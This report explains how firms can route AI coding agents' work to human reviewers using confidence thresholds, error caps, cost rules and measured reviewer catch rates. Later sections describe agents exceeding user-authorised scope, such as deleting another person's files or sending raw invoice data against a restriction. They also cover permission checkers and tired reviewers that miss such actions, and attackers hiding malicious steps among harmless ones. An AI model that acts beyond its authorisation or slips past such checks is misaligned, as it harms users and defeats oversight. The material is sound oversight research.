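| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 100 | 1 | 1.0% | 3.8% |
| 95% | 200 | 4 | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 90% | 300 | 9 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 85% | 400 | 18 | 4.5% | 6.1% |
| 80% | 450 | 27 | 6.0% | 7.7% |

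The firm stops at 85%, where the upper limit first exceeds 5%, and sets its threshold at 90%. At that threshold, it would accept about 600 of its 1,000 weekly changes. If it had looked only at observed error rates, it would have chosen 85% and accepted about 800. But a true error rate of 6% could easily produce 18 errors in 400 changes.

Stopping at the first failure matters because testing every threshold and keeping the lowest one that passed would give the firm several chances to get a lucky result. Geifman and El-Yaniv instead address this by testing only a few thresholds, nine for a sample of 500, and dividing the 10% chance of failure among them, so each threshold has to pass a stricter test.

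The 90% certainty means that if many firms drew their own samples and followed these steps, at least nine in ten would choose a threshold with a true accepted-error rate of 5% or less. Even if a firm's true rate were 4%, it would exceed 5% in some weeks, accepting more than 30 wrong changes out of 600.

A lower cap on the error rate requires a larger sample. Even if every accepted change in the sample were correct, the firm would need to sample 45 changes to support a cap of 5% and 230 to support a cap of 1%.

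The cap also counts all errors equally, so a firm could meet it even if most of the errors that got through were in the payment system. Lonkar proposes separate limits for critical items such as amounts and account numbers, so that good results elsewhere cannot offset errors in those items. The firm could set a separate limit for payment code, but it would need to sample payment changes separately.

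#### How well the guarantee works

Jung and colleagues tested their method on language models that judge which of two texts people would prefer. A judgement counted as correct if it matched the human preference. They used 500 past cases to choose thresholds and repeated the test with 1,000 random splits of the data.

In a test on summaries, the target was 90% agreement with people. Applying a threshold of 0.9 to GPT-4's unadjusted confidence met the target in only 42% of runs, and choosing the threshold from GPT-4's observed error rate met it in 47.5%. The full method, which tried cheaper models first and passed uncertain cases to stronger ones, met the target in 90.8% of runs, satisfying the chosen guarantee of 90%. It accepted 56% of cases, compared with 58% for the observed-rate method, so the guarantee reduced coverage only slightly in this test.

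Agents' stated confidence calls for similar caution. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audits. In one, the agent had to work out from a patient's records whether the patient had developed a kidney injury after a CT scan. The researchers chose each threshold on 375 cases and tested it on the other 375. They measured the reliability of the whole process, assuming human reviewers resolved 90% of escalated cases correctly. A threshold passed if the lower limit on reliability in the second 375 cases met the target.

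Across the range of targets tried, only 46% of thresholds that just met the target in the first half passed. When thresholds had to exceed the target by five points in the first half, 95% passed. Even with that margin, one system, GLM-5.2, failed at a target of 76%. Its measured reliability was 76.2%, but the lower limit was 72.5%.

Some agents also give the firm few thresholds to choose from. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values in the audits, while GPT-5.4-mini used 36. Gemini had no usable threshold at the 76% target, so meeting the target meant sending every case to review. Qwen-3.7-Plus's nearest usable threshold gave 87% reliability, well above the target, so 62% of its cases went to review. MiniMax-M3 was equally accurate and slightly worse at ranking its work, yet only 34% of its cases needed review. All the systems had to state their confidence as a percentage,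 so asking for a percentage does not ensure that an agent will use the whole scale.

#### The least the firm must escalate

If an agent makes more errors than the cap allows, the firm has to escalate some of its work however good the predictions are. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the minimum:

minimum share escalated = (base error rate − cap) / (1 − cap)

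The formula applies to an agent that ranks its work perfectly, so that the firm escalates only wrong changes until the rest meet the cap. In the example above, the base error rate is 10% and the cap is 5%, so the minimum escalation rate is 0.05/0.95, or about 5%. The firm escalates 40% of changes because the ranking is imperfect and the sample is limited.

For an agent that is wrong 65% of the time, as GPT-5.2-Codex was on SWE-bench Pro, the minimum share of work to escalate is 63%. A firm can calculate this minimum before it spends anything on better predictions. If it exceeds what the firm's reviewers can handle, the firm needs a more accurate agent, easier tasks or a looser cap on errors.

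### When past changes are a poor guide

The guarantee assumes that future changes come from the same mix as past ones and that each past change is independent evidence, but either assumption can fail.

Kotte chose thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another, using tasks such as finding names in text and answering factual questions. The error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 transfers, and adjusting the threshold with a standard method as results came in did not reduce that number. The test was hard because the base error rate in these transfers was above the target. Jung and colleagues tested a milder change, choosing thresholds on the outputs of one group of chatbots and applying them to the outputs of others. Their method still met its targets in more than 90% of runs. The firm might therefore be able to keep its threshold after a small change in its work, but it should choose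 a new one when it changes the agent's model or gives the agent a different codebase.

Independence is a particular problem for agents because several attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. They therefore provide less evidence than the same number of attempts at different tasks. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that judge whether agents have completed their tasks. In one of its collections, 520 attempts at 13 terminal tasks provided only about as much evidence as 30 independent attempts.

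On a collection of web tasks, the standard calculation allowed a threshold that automated 98% of the judgements. When the researchers repeatedly drew new sets of tasks from the same collection, the error rate exceeded the cap in 17.5% of draws, although the calculation was supposed to limit this to 5%. Their simulations did not reproduce the failure, so its size in other settings is uncertain.

They propose testing each threshold on many such redrawn sets, keeping all attempts at a task together, and approving it only if the error rate stays below the cap in nearly all the sets. In their simulations, thresholds approved this way exceeded the allowed error rate in at most 1% of trials, even with only 20 tasks. The firm could do the same by grouping changes that belong to one feature or project. If its 500 past changes came from a dozen projects, the upper limits in the table above would probably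 be too low.

### When reviewer hours are fixed

Suppose the firm's reviewers have 100 hours a week and a review takes half an hour, so they can review 200 changes a week. The threshold of 90% would send them 400. If the firm lowers the threshold to 85%, the reviews fit, but the lowest cap its past results would support is about 6.1%, above the original 5%. To keep the original cap, the firm has to find more reviewers or let some changes wait.

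If the firm works from costs instead, it should first review the changes where each hour of review prevents the largest expected loss, which are not always the ones with the lowest confidence. Suppose one change has a 60% chance of being correct, an error would cost $100 and a review takes half an hour. Reviewing it prevents an expected loss of $40, or $80 per hour. Another change has a 95% chance of being correct, but an error would cost $2,000 and a review takes an hour. Reviewing it prevents an expected loss of $100 per hour, so it should go first. If its review took two hours, it would save only $50 per hour and should go second.

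When all reviews take equally long, this ranking is equivalent to raising the review cost in the cost rule until the escalations fit the available hours. If the firm has to raise it from $50 to $120, the threshold for changes with a $1,000 error cost falls from 0.95 to 0.88. Changes with a $100 error cost never go to review, because their expected loss can't exceed $100, which is less than $120. One more review would then save about $120 in expected losses and cost $50, which is a good argument for adding reviewers.

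Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, also consider how easily a reviewer can fix the error. They score each answer by multiplying its risk of being wrong by the error's fixability and seriousness, then dividing by the cost of review. They tested this on 720 answers to financial and scientific questions, half of them wrong, with capacity to review 144.

Ranking by risk alone and ranking by the full score found almost the same number of wrong answers, close to the maximum possible. But about 102 of the errors found by the full score could be fixed from the available evidence, compared with 43 for risk alone. The full score also left more of the serious errors unreviewed, because they were often harder to fix, and it never selected answers that overstated the scope of a finding.

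The researchers planted the test's errors and used fixed rules to decide which ones were repairable. The test gave no credit for blocking a wrong answer without repairing it. The firm can refuse to merge a change even if nobody knows how to fix it, so fixability should count for less in its queue than in this test.

More escalation can also make each review worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer whose reliability falls as escalations accumulate, so the best threshold depends on the reviewer's current workload.

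### Who should apply the rule

The firm could tell the agent what errors and reviews cost and let it decide when to escalate. Or it could ask the agent only how likely it is to succeed and have ordinary software compare that estimate with the threshold.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how well models decide for themselves when to escalate. They gave eight models from four families tasks based on recorded human decisions, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan and whether people would call a comment toxic. Each model made a prediction and then chose to act on it or escalate. In the main test, the prompt also stated how accurate a simple statistical model was on similar cases. The researchers varied this stated accuracy to find the level at which each of the eight models escalated half the time, which they call the model's implicit threshold.

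The implicit thresholds ranged from about 53% for GPT-5-mini to above 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A threshold above 100% means that, on the fitted trend, the model would escalate more than half the time even if it were certain to be right. Thresholds also differed within the same model family, with GPT-5-nano at 91%, 38 points above GPT-5-mini. The prompts didn't specify costs, so none of the thresholds was wrong in itself. But if a firm switched models without stating a rule, its review queue could grow or shrink sharply.

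The researchers then removed the signal and used each model's escalation rate to infer the model's estimate of its own accuracy. The models were overconfident in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition. On average, GPT-5-mini's inferred estimate was 80% and its actual accuracy was 78%, but in individual conditions the estimate ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high. Overconfidence did not predict a low threshold, since Mixtral 8x7B was overconfident and still escalated most of the time.

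#### Stating the costs

The researchers next told two models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, which makes 75% the best threshold. The table shows how often each model made the right decision under that rule when the prompt included the accuracy signal.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Costs not stated, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
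| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs hardly helped Qwen unless it could also reason at length. Even with stated costs and lengthy reasoning, Qwen made the wrong decision about one time in five and GPT-5-mini about one time in eight. Both models already had the accuracy figure from the signal, so they only had to compare it with 75%.

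After fine-tuning, Qwen made the right decision almost every time, including on film recommendations, which were not in its training data. The researchers had trained it on worked examples of reading the accuracy from the signal, multiplying the error rate by the cost ratio and comparing the result with the cost of escalating. When they removed the signal, Qwen made the right decision about 84% of the time. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but with a made-up accuracy figure, typically between 75% and 85%. When an error cost four times as much as escalating, its decisions were right only 48% to 68% of the time.

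The training therefore taught the model a calculation that software can do with one line of code. The firm's harder problem is getting a reliable probability, and the fine-tuned model got its probability from the prompt.

#### Taking the decision away from the model

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, compared models' own decisions to answer a question or abstain with the decisions produced by applying the same rule from outside the model. A correct answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points, and abstaining earned nothing. With a penalty of 10 points, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident. With a penalty of 100, it should be at least 99% confident.

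The models almost never abstained, however high the penalty was. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference. The researchers then applied the threshold to the models' stated confidence and ignored the models' own decisions. On a set of very hard questions with penalties of 10 or more, this raised the average score of all ten models. GPT-5-nano's score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.69 to almost zero, and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.52 to −0.17.

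All ten scores were still below zero, so every model would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. The software applied the rule correctly, but it used the models' raw confidence, which was far too high. The firm needs to correct the confidence estimates before its software compares them with the threshold.

In apparent contrast, Barkan and colleagues found that models accepted or declined coding contracts fairly rationally given their own predictions, but a success in that experiment gained as much as a failure lost, so a confident model was right to accept. Wang and colleagues also found that decisions mostly matched stated confidence when penalties were low, but the models did not become more cautious as penalties rose. The firm would need them to do so for changes to its payment system.

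The evidence favours having software, rather than the agent, compare the agent's reported confidence with the threshold. The firm can then set a different threshold for each kind of change, update it when costs or reviewer hours change, and use the same rule for every agent. None of this requires retraining a model or relying on it to follow a prompt.

The agent should still be free to stop and ask during the work, since it may discover that a request is ambiguous before there is any result for the software to assess. The firm can also let the agent escalate work that the software would have accepted, but it shouldn't let the agent override the software's decision to escalate. Some actions should go to a person regardless of the prediction.

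## Estimating how much review is saved

Before adopting a threshold, the firm can use past changes to estimate how many reviews the threshold would save and how many errors it would let through. The acceptance curve shows both by plotting the accepted-error rate against the share of work accepted without review. Researchers usually call it the risk–coverage curve, and *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) credits it to work El-Yaniv published in 2010.

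### Drawing the curve from past tasks

The firm needs past changes with known results, including changes the agent was confident about. It sorts them from the highest prediction to the lowest and works down the list. At each point, it records what share of the list it has covered and what share of the changes so far were wrong. For the 500 past changes in the previous section, accepting the top 20% gave an error rate of 1%, the top 40% gave 2%, the top 80% gave 4.5%, and accepting everything gave 10%.

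The curve always ends at the agent's overall error rate, because at that point the firm accepts everything. If the agent can't rank its work at all, the curve is roughly flat, since the work it is most confident in is no better than the rest. If it ranks well, the curve stays low until the firm has accepted most of the work. Recalibration leaves the curve unchanged unless it reorders the predictions. An agent that states only a few different predictions gives a curve with few points.

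Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, where a smaller area is better. But the area averages over every share of accepted work, including shares the firm would never choose. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which tests language models on scientific claims, also reports the error rate when a model answers 80% or 90% of cases. These error rates are more useful to a firm that knows how many changes its reviewers can handle. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), on software that identifies molecules, instead sets a target error rate and reports how much work the software can accept. The paper then checks the error rate on separate data, as the firm should.

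The firm should also draw a separate curve for each agent. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) warns that pooling predictions corrected in different ways can give quite a different result from averaging separate curves.

### Two weeks of changes

The following example uses the costs from the previous section, $50 for a review and $1,000 for a wrong change that gets through. It assumes that reviewers catch every error, though real reviewers miss some. Reviewing all 1,000 changes therefore costs $50,000, no matter how many are wrong.

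The example also assumes that the agent's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for correct changes and one for wrong changes. (The scores could be the log-odds of its predictions, which have no upper or lower limit.) If the centres of the curves are *d* standard deviations apart, then

AUROC = Φ(*d* / √2)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point *x* standard deviations above its centre. An AUROC of 0.58 means that the centres are only 0.29 standard deviations apart, so the curves almost coincide. An AUROC of 0.90 puts them 1.81 apart.

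In week A, 35% of the changes are correct and the AUROC is 0.58, as Kaddour and colleagues measured for GPT-5.2-Codex on finished patches. The firm accepts the 200 changes with the highest scores, which puts the cutoff 0.95 standard deviations above the centre of the wrong changes' scores. About 17% of the 650 wrong changes (111) and 25% of the 350 correct changes (89) score above the cutoff. The 111 wrong changes it accepts cost the firm $111,000, and reviewing the other 800 changes costs $40,000. The total is $151,000, about three times the cost of reviewing everything.

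In week B, 95% of the changes are correct and the AUROC is 0.90. The firm accepts the top 800 without review. About 10 of the 50 wrong changes (20%) score above the cutoff, along with 790 of the 950 correct ones (83%). The errors cost about $10,000 and the 200 reviews cost another $10,000, for a total of $20,000. Reviewing everything would cost $50,000, and so would reviewing nothing, because all 50 wrong changes would get through.

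The table gives points on the acceptance curve for each week, with the total cost.

| Changes accepted | Week A: error rate | Week A: cost | Week B: error rate | Week B: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $50,000 | – | $50,000 |
| 200 | 56% | $151,000 | 0.1% | $40,000 |
| 400 | 59% | $265,000 | 0.3% | $31,000 |
| 600 | 61% | $385,000 | 0.6% | $23,000 |
| 800 | 63% | $513,000 | 1.2% | $20,000 |
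| 900 | 64% | $579,000 | 2.0% | $23,000 |
| 1,000 | 65% | $650,000 | 5.0% | $50,000 |

A stricter cutoff would not help in week A. Even among the ten changes with the highest scores, four or five would be wrong, so the firm should review every change.

In week B, accepting 900 changes costs more than accepting 800, although the accepted-error rate is only 2%. The extra 100 changes include about eight wrong ones, which cost $8,000, while skipping their reviews saves $5,000. The accepted-error rate is an average over all the accepted work, so it can be low even when the last changes accepted are too risky. The firm should look at how many errors each additional batch contains to find the cheapest point.

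### The base rate and the ranking

Week B has both a higher base rate and better discrimination than week A. The next table separates the effects of these two differences. For each case, it compares the firm's weekly cost at the lowest-cost threshold with the cost of reviewing everything or reviewing nothing, whichever is cheaper.

| Share of changes correct | Without predictions | AUROC 0.58 | AUROC 0.90 |
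|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | $50,000 (review all) | $50,000 | $48,700 |
| 80% | $50,000 (review all) | $50,000 | $36,600 |
| 95% | $50,000 (either) | $44,600 | $19,800 |
| 99% | $10,000 (review none) | $10,000 | $7,000 |

Better discrimination alone hardly helps in week A. If the AUROC rose to 0.90 but the agent was still right only 35% of the time, the firm could safely accept about 52 changes and would save $1,300 a week. With a high base rate but poor discrimination, the firm saves $5,400. With a high base rate and good discrimination, it saves about $30,000.

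Week B is close to the best case for routing, because reviewing everything and reviewing nothing cost the same. At a base rate of 99%, the firm could stop reviewing and pay $10,000 a week for the errors. Good predictions would then save only another $3,000. If an agent is that reliable and its errors are that cheap, most of the saving comes from its reliability rather than from the predictions.

Real scores may not follow bell curves. Two agents can have the same AUROC and different acceptance curves, because AUROC weights every pair of a correct and a wrong change equally, while the errors the firm accepts are only the wrong changes that score above its threshold. An agent that makes a few very confident mistakes could have a high AUROC, and those mistakes would still pass at any practical threshold. The firm should use the bell curves for a rough estimate and rely on its own acceptance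 curve once it has enough data.

Estimating the error rate among accepted changes takes a lot of data when errors are rare. A sample of 500 changes from a week like B would contain about 25 wrong changes, with about five among the 400 with the highest confidence. Five errors in 400 are consistent with a true error rate from 0.4% to 2.9%. If the firm accepts 800 changes a week, it would miss between 3 and 23 errors, at a weekly cost between $13,000 and $33,000. Routing would cost less than full review across that range, but the firm couldn't promise a saving of exactly $30,000.

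The share of changes accepted without review can also overstate the time saved, since agents may be most confident about short, simple changes. Suppose the 800 accepted changes would have taken 20 minutes each to review and the other 200 take an hour each. The firm skips 80% of its reviews but saves only 57% of its review time. It can estimate this better by recording how long past reviews took and adding up the times for the changes it would have accepted.

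### Where the ranking is good enough

Stated confidence seems to be a more useful trigger for human review when agents answer questions than when they write software. A small study from July 2026 tested it on 2,004 decisions by Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash across four benchmarks. Confidence was a useful signal on structured question answering but had little value on SWE-bench Verified, the software benchmark. Each combination of model and benchmark had about 250 decisions on average. That is enough to suggest a difference between kinds of work, but the exact figures may not apply to other models.

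On question answering, how well confidence predicts errors also varies widely between models. *A benchmark for whether AI agent actions can be gated*, a funding proposal by the maintainer of an open-source tool that blocks low-confidence actions, reports an analysis of 321,105 answers from 15 chat models. The AUROC was 0.71 overall, 0.83 for GPT-4o and 0.57 for Mixtral. According to the proposal, a threshold tuned on one model could therefore miss almost every failure on a cheaper one, and the missed failures would not be visible in the logs. These are older models, and the proposal leaves open whether confidence also predicts errors in agents' actions, such as sending an email or running a command.

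Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents*, tested a task closer to escalation. They wrote 400 synthetic healthcare episodes in which a model had to answer, ask for clarification, decline or hand over to a person. Some episodes had missing or contradictory information, or a warning sign that appeared after the request. They counted a missed handover as five times as bad as an unnecessary one. Five small open-weight models stated their confidence in each decision, and the AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.77.

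The researchers then used 80 of the episodes to find the best rule for overriding a model's decision based on its confidence alone. For all five models, the best rule they found left every decision unchanged, so confidence gave no benefit. The largest model, Qwen3.5-9B, was the best calibrated, but its AUROC was only 0.67.

Simple rules that searched the text for contradictions, missing information and dangerous symptoms worked much better. Without the rules, the models missed between 32% and 97% of the handovers they should have made, even when prompted to check for such problems. A controller that combined the rules with confidence missed between 12% and 24%, but made more unnecessary handovers. For every model, the rules did at least as well without the confidence score. But they depended on particular phrases. When the researchers reworded 30 of these phrases, the rules matched none of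 the new versions. In addition, one person wrote the correct answers for the episodes, and no clinicians reviewed them. The firm could try similar rules based on which files a change touches, since these wouldn't depend on wording.

#### Training a separate scorer

A model trained to recognise other models' errors can rank answers much better than the models' own confidence. Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Pinocchio*, trained such a scorer on 32,419 answers from seven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. It reads the question and the answer, then estimates the probability that the answer is correct. On 1,953 answers to questions it had not seen, its AUROC was 0.86, compared with 0.61 for the models' stated confidence. (The researchers did not rerun the stated-confidence test for the newest models.)

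If those AUROCs held for the firm's changes in a week when 95% were correct, the lowest cost under the bell-curve calculation would be about $43,000 with stated confidence and $23,000 with the trained scorer. The scorer also works on models it was not trained on, with an average AUROC of 0.81 on 13 other models, including GPT-6 Astra. Its probabilities were less reliable on new models, but on four open-weight ones, recalibrating with 100 labelled answers cut the average calibration error from 0.26 to 0.08.

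The firm couldn't apply this scorer to its code as is, because the researchers trained it on benchmark questions with known answers and cut each answer to 800 characters, much shorter than a typical change to several files. The firm would need to train its own version on past changes and test whether it ranks them as well as the original ranked benchmark answers. Still, the result is a reason to try this before spending more effort on the wording of the confidence question.

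### A randomised trial in breast screening

The strongest field evidence that a machine's score can safely reduce human checking comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this standard reading or to a process where an AI risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read the mammogram.

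The score comes from a classifier trained to detect signs of cancer in images. It is not an agent's statement about its own work, so the trial does not show that self-reported confidence can serve the same purpose.

In the study by Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, software scored each scan from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of scans would receive each score. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. In practice, 7.2% of the scans in the AI group scored 10.

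*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) added the results for interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
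| Scan readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

In the AI group, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false positives. The trial mainly tested whether interval cancers would increase. Their rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the standard group (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This ruled out an increase of 20% or more, the limit the researchers had set in advance, but did not establish that AI reduced interval cancers. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial also did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis.

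Like week B, MASAI had a high base rate and good discrimination. More than 99% of the women had no cancer diagnosed, counting both screening and interval cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports an AUROC of 0.93 for a newer version of the software. The version used in the trial gave 87% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening a score of 10, but it gave that score to only 45% of interval cancers. So even a good classifier gave lower scores to many of the cancers that screening missed.

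Unlike the firm's plan, the trial had at least one radiologist read every scan, so it did not test leaving low-risk scans unread. The closest equivalent would be a firm that normally requires two reviewers for each change and drops the second when the risk score is low. The results provide much less evidence about dropping the only reviewer.

Routing was also only part of the intervention. For scans scored 8 or higher, the software marked suspicious areas, which radiologists were told to view after first reading the scan without them. Radiologists could also see the risk score. The marks and the score may both have helped them find more cancers, so the trial can't separate the effect of routing from the effect of the extra information. The radiologists didn't simply follow the score. They called back for further tests only 39% of the women whose scans were among the 1.2% that the software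 rated most suspicious.

The 44% saving is a reduction in the number of readings, and the trial did not report how long the readings took. If 7.2% of scans had been read twice and the rest once, the saving would have been about 46%. Some of the difference probably comes from meetings about difficult cases and from scans that the software failed to score, which went through standard reading.

The firm could run a similar trial by randomly assigning changes to routing or full review, then comparing review hours and the number of defects found later. MASAI needed about 100,000 women because interval cancers affect fewer than two in 1,000. The firm would need fewer changes if its defects are more common than that, but it would have to follow both groups long enough to find the defects that review missed.

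## Making sure human review catches errors

If reviewers miss some wrong changes, the cost rule for escalation has to include the catch rate, *r*. When the firm sends a change to a reviewer, it pays for the review and still bears the cost of any error the reviewer misses:

review cost + (1 − *r*) × (1 − *p*) × error cost

Accepting the change without review costs (1 − *p*) × error cost on average. Escalating is therefore cheaper when

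review cost < *r* × (1 − *p*) × error cost

which gives the adjusted rule:

escalate if *p* < 1 − review cost / (*r* × error cost)

The table applies this rule when a review costs $50 and an error costs $1,000. The last column shows how much routing would save in week B compared with reviewing nothing, which costs $50,000. Week B is the earlier example in which 95% of changes were correct and the AUROC was 0.90.

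| Catch rate | Threshold | Weekly saving from routing |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.95 | $30,000 |
| 50% | 0.90 | $11,000 |
| 13.6% | 0.63 | $800 |
| 5% | 0 (never escalate) | none |

The threshold falls only because review is worth less when reviewers miss more errors, and the unreviewed work is no safer. A change with an 80% chance of being correct has an expected loss of $200 without review. A perfect reviewer would cut the total cost to $50, and one who catches half of all errors would cut it to $150. With a catch rate of 13.6%, the total would be $223, so the firm should skip the review, but it still loses $200 on average.

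The firm would gain much more from improving its reviews. Raising the catch rate from 50% to 75% would prevent another $50 of expected losses on this change, so the firm could spend twice as much on the review and break even.

Errors that reviewers miss also matter to a firm that caps its error rate. In week B, about 10 of the 800 changes that skip review are wrong, as are 40 of the 200 that reviewers see. If reviewers catch half of those 40, the other 20 enter the codebase, twice as many as from the changes that skip review.

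### How often people stop a dangerous action

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts. Even careful users would approve most of them, because most commands are harmless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they look at plans more closely.

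Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. Anthropic's automatic classifier, a separate model that checks commands before they run, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers blocked only six commands that the classifier allowed, so using both checks would have blocked only 943.

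Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

The testers worked in a study environment with none of their own code or data at risk. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. An engineer protecting a live payment system might be more careful. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the results in the announcement that made the classifier the default. The 13.6% figure can't be used as an estimate of the catch rate of the firm's reviewers, because approving a command takes seconds and they may spend half an hour on a change. But it does give the firm a reason to measure that rate before relying on a figure as high as two thirds.

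#### What automatic checkers miss

The classifier makes mistakes too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that a version running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The classifier also missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside the company, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In later tests with synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

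Independent tests found much higher miss rates when users had not spelled out what the agent was allowed to do. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the automatic checkers in three products on software operations tasks. The checkers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. In one task, the user asked an agent to delete old experiment files without specifying whose files. The agent tried to delete another person's files, and the checker approved the deletion.

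Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor the information the agent had retrieved. Stronger models did not reliably help. Adding a sentence stating the permitted scope cut the miss rates to between 8% and 26%, and the checkers also blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents redid the tasks with the scope stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions.

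Human reviewers would probably have the same difficulty enforcing a rule that nobody wrote down, so the firm should state the limits of each task before the agent starts. It can then use an automatic checker to stop dangerous commands and let its engineers focus on whether the code is correct, which these checkers do not assess.

### Why reviewers miss errors

People who approve one harmless request after another stop paying close attention, a problem known as approval fatigue, and some stop looking altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents' handling of files, and in 80 of them users had let the agent act without asking. Otherwise, they would have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. The prompts also often gave users little information to judge by. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises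 whatever code the script contains.

Long queues have a similar effect. As the volume grew at the company that He and colleagues studied, the median reviewer still commented on about three code changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Most of the extra reviewing therefore left no sign of scrutiny, although some of those reviewers may have read the code carefully and found nothing to criticise.

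If reviewers tire quickly enough, escalating more work can let more errors through. The simulated reviewer in *Oversight Has a Capacity* catches everything for the first 25 reviews and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. When the system escalated all 125 actions in the test, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it escalated 64% of the actions. An attacker could exploit this by burying a malicious action among harmless ones. These results depend on an assumed rate of fatigue that nobody has measured in people who review agents' work.

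#### Anchoring and loss of skill

Reviewers can also anchor on the agent's account of its work. The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites evidence that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. If an agent reports that it fixed a timeout and that all tests pass, the reviewer may check only the timeout and the tests.

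This is a particular risk for defects that the tests don't reveal. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly failed, and sometimes contained a silent defect, which passed the automatic checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, some never produced evidence that would have exposed the defect, and others saw such evidence but misread it. The firm's reviewers would mostly face silent defects, because its software can reject changes that fail their tests before a person sees them.

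Over time, reviewers may lose the skills they need. Mitchell and colleagues apply an argument the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made about industrial automation in 1983. She argued that as a system takes over more work, people get less practice but must still handle the cases it can't. Routing could make this worse for the firm's engineers, who would write less code and review mainly the changes the agent reported low confidence in. The evidence that people who supervise AI agents lose skills this way is still early and relies partly on their own accounts.

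Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotation between tasks and regular work without AI. They also recommend that the person who approves the work should not benefit from its approval. At the firm, an engineer whose project is waiting for a change should therefore not be the only reviewer of that change.

### What to send the reviewer

A reviewer who is asked only to approve a change has to work out what could be wrong with it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies how much better people do with more information. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, but the agent has filled the file with raw invoice rows.

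Eighty volunteers tested four versions of the approval screen, with 20 assigned to each. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's restrictions.

| Screen | Violations approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact action added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| User's restrictions and a full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
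| Same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

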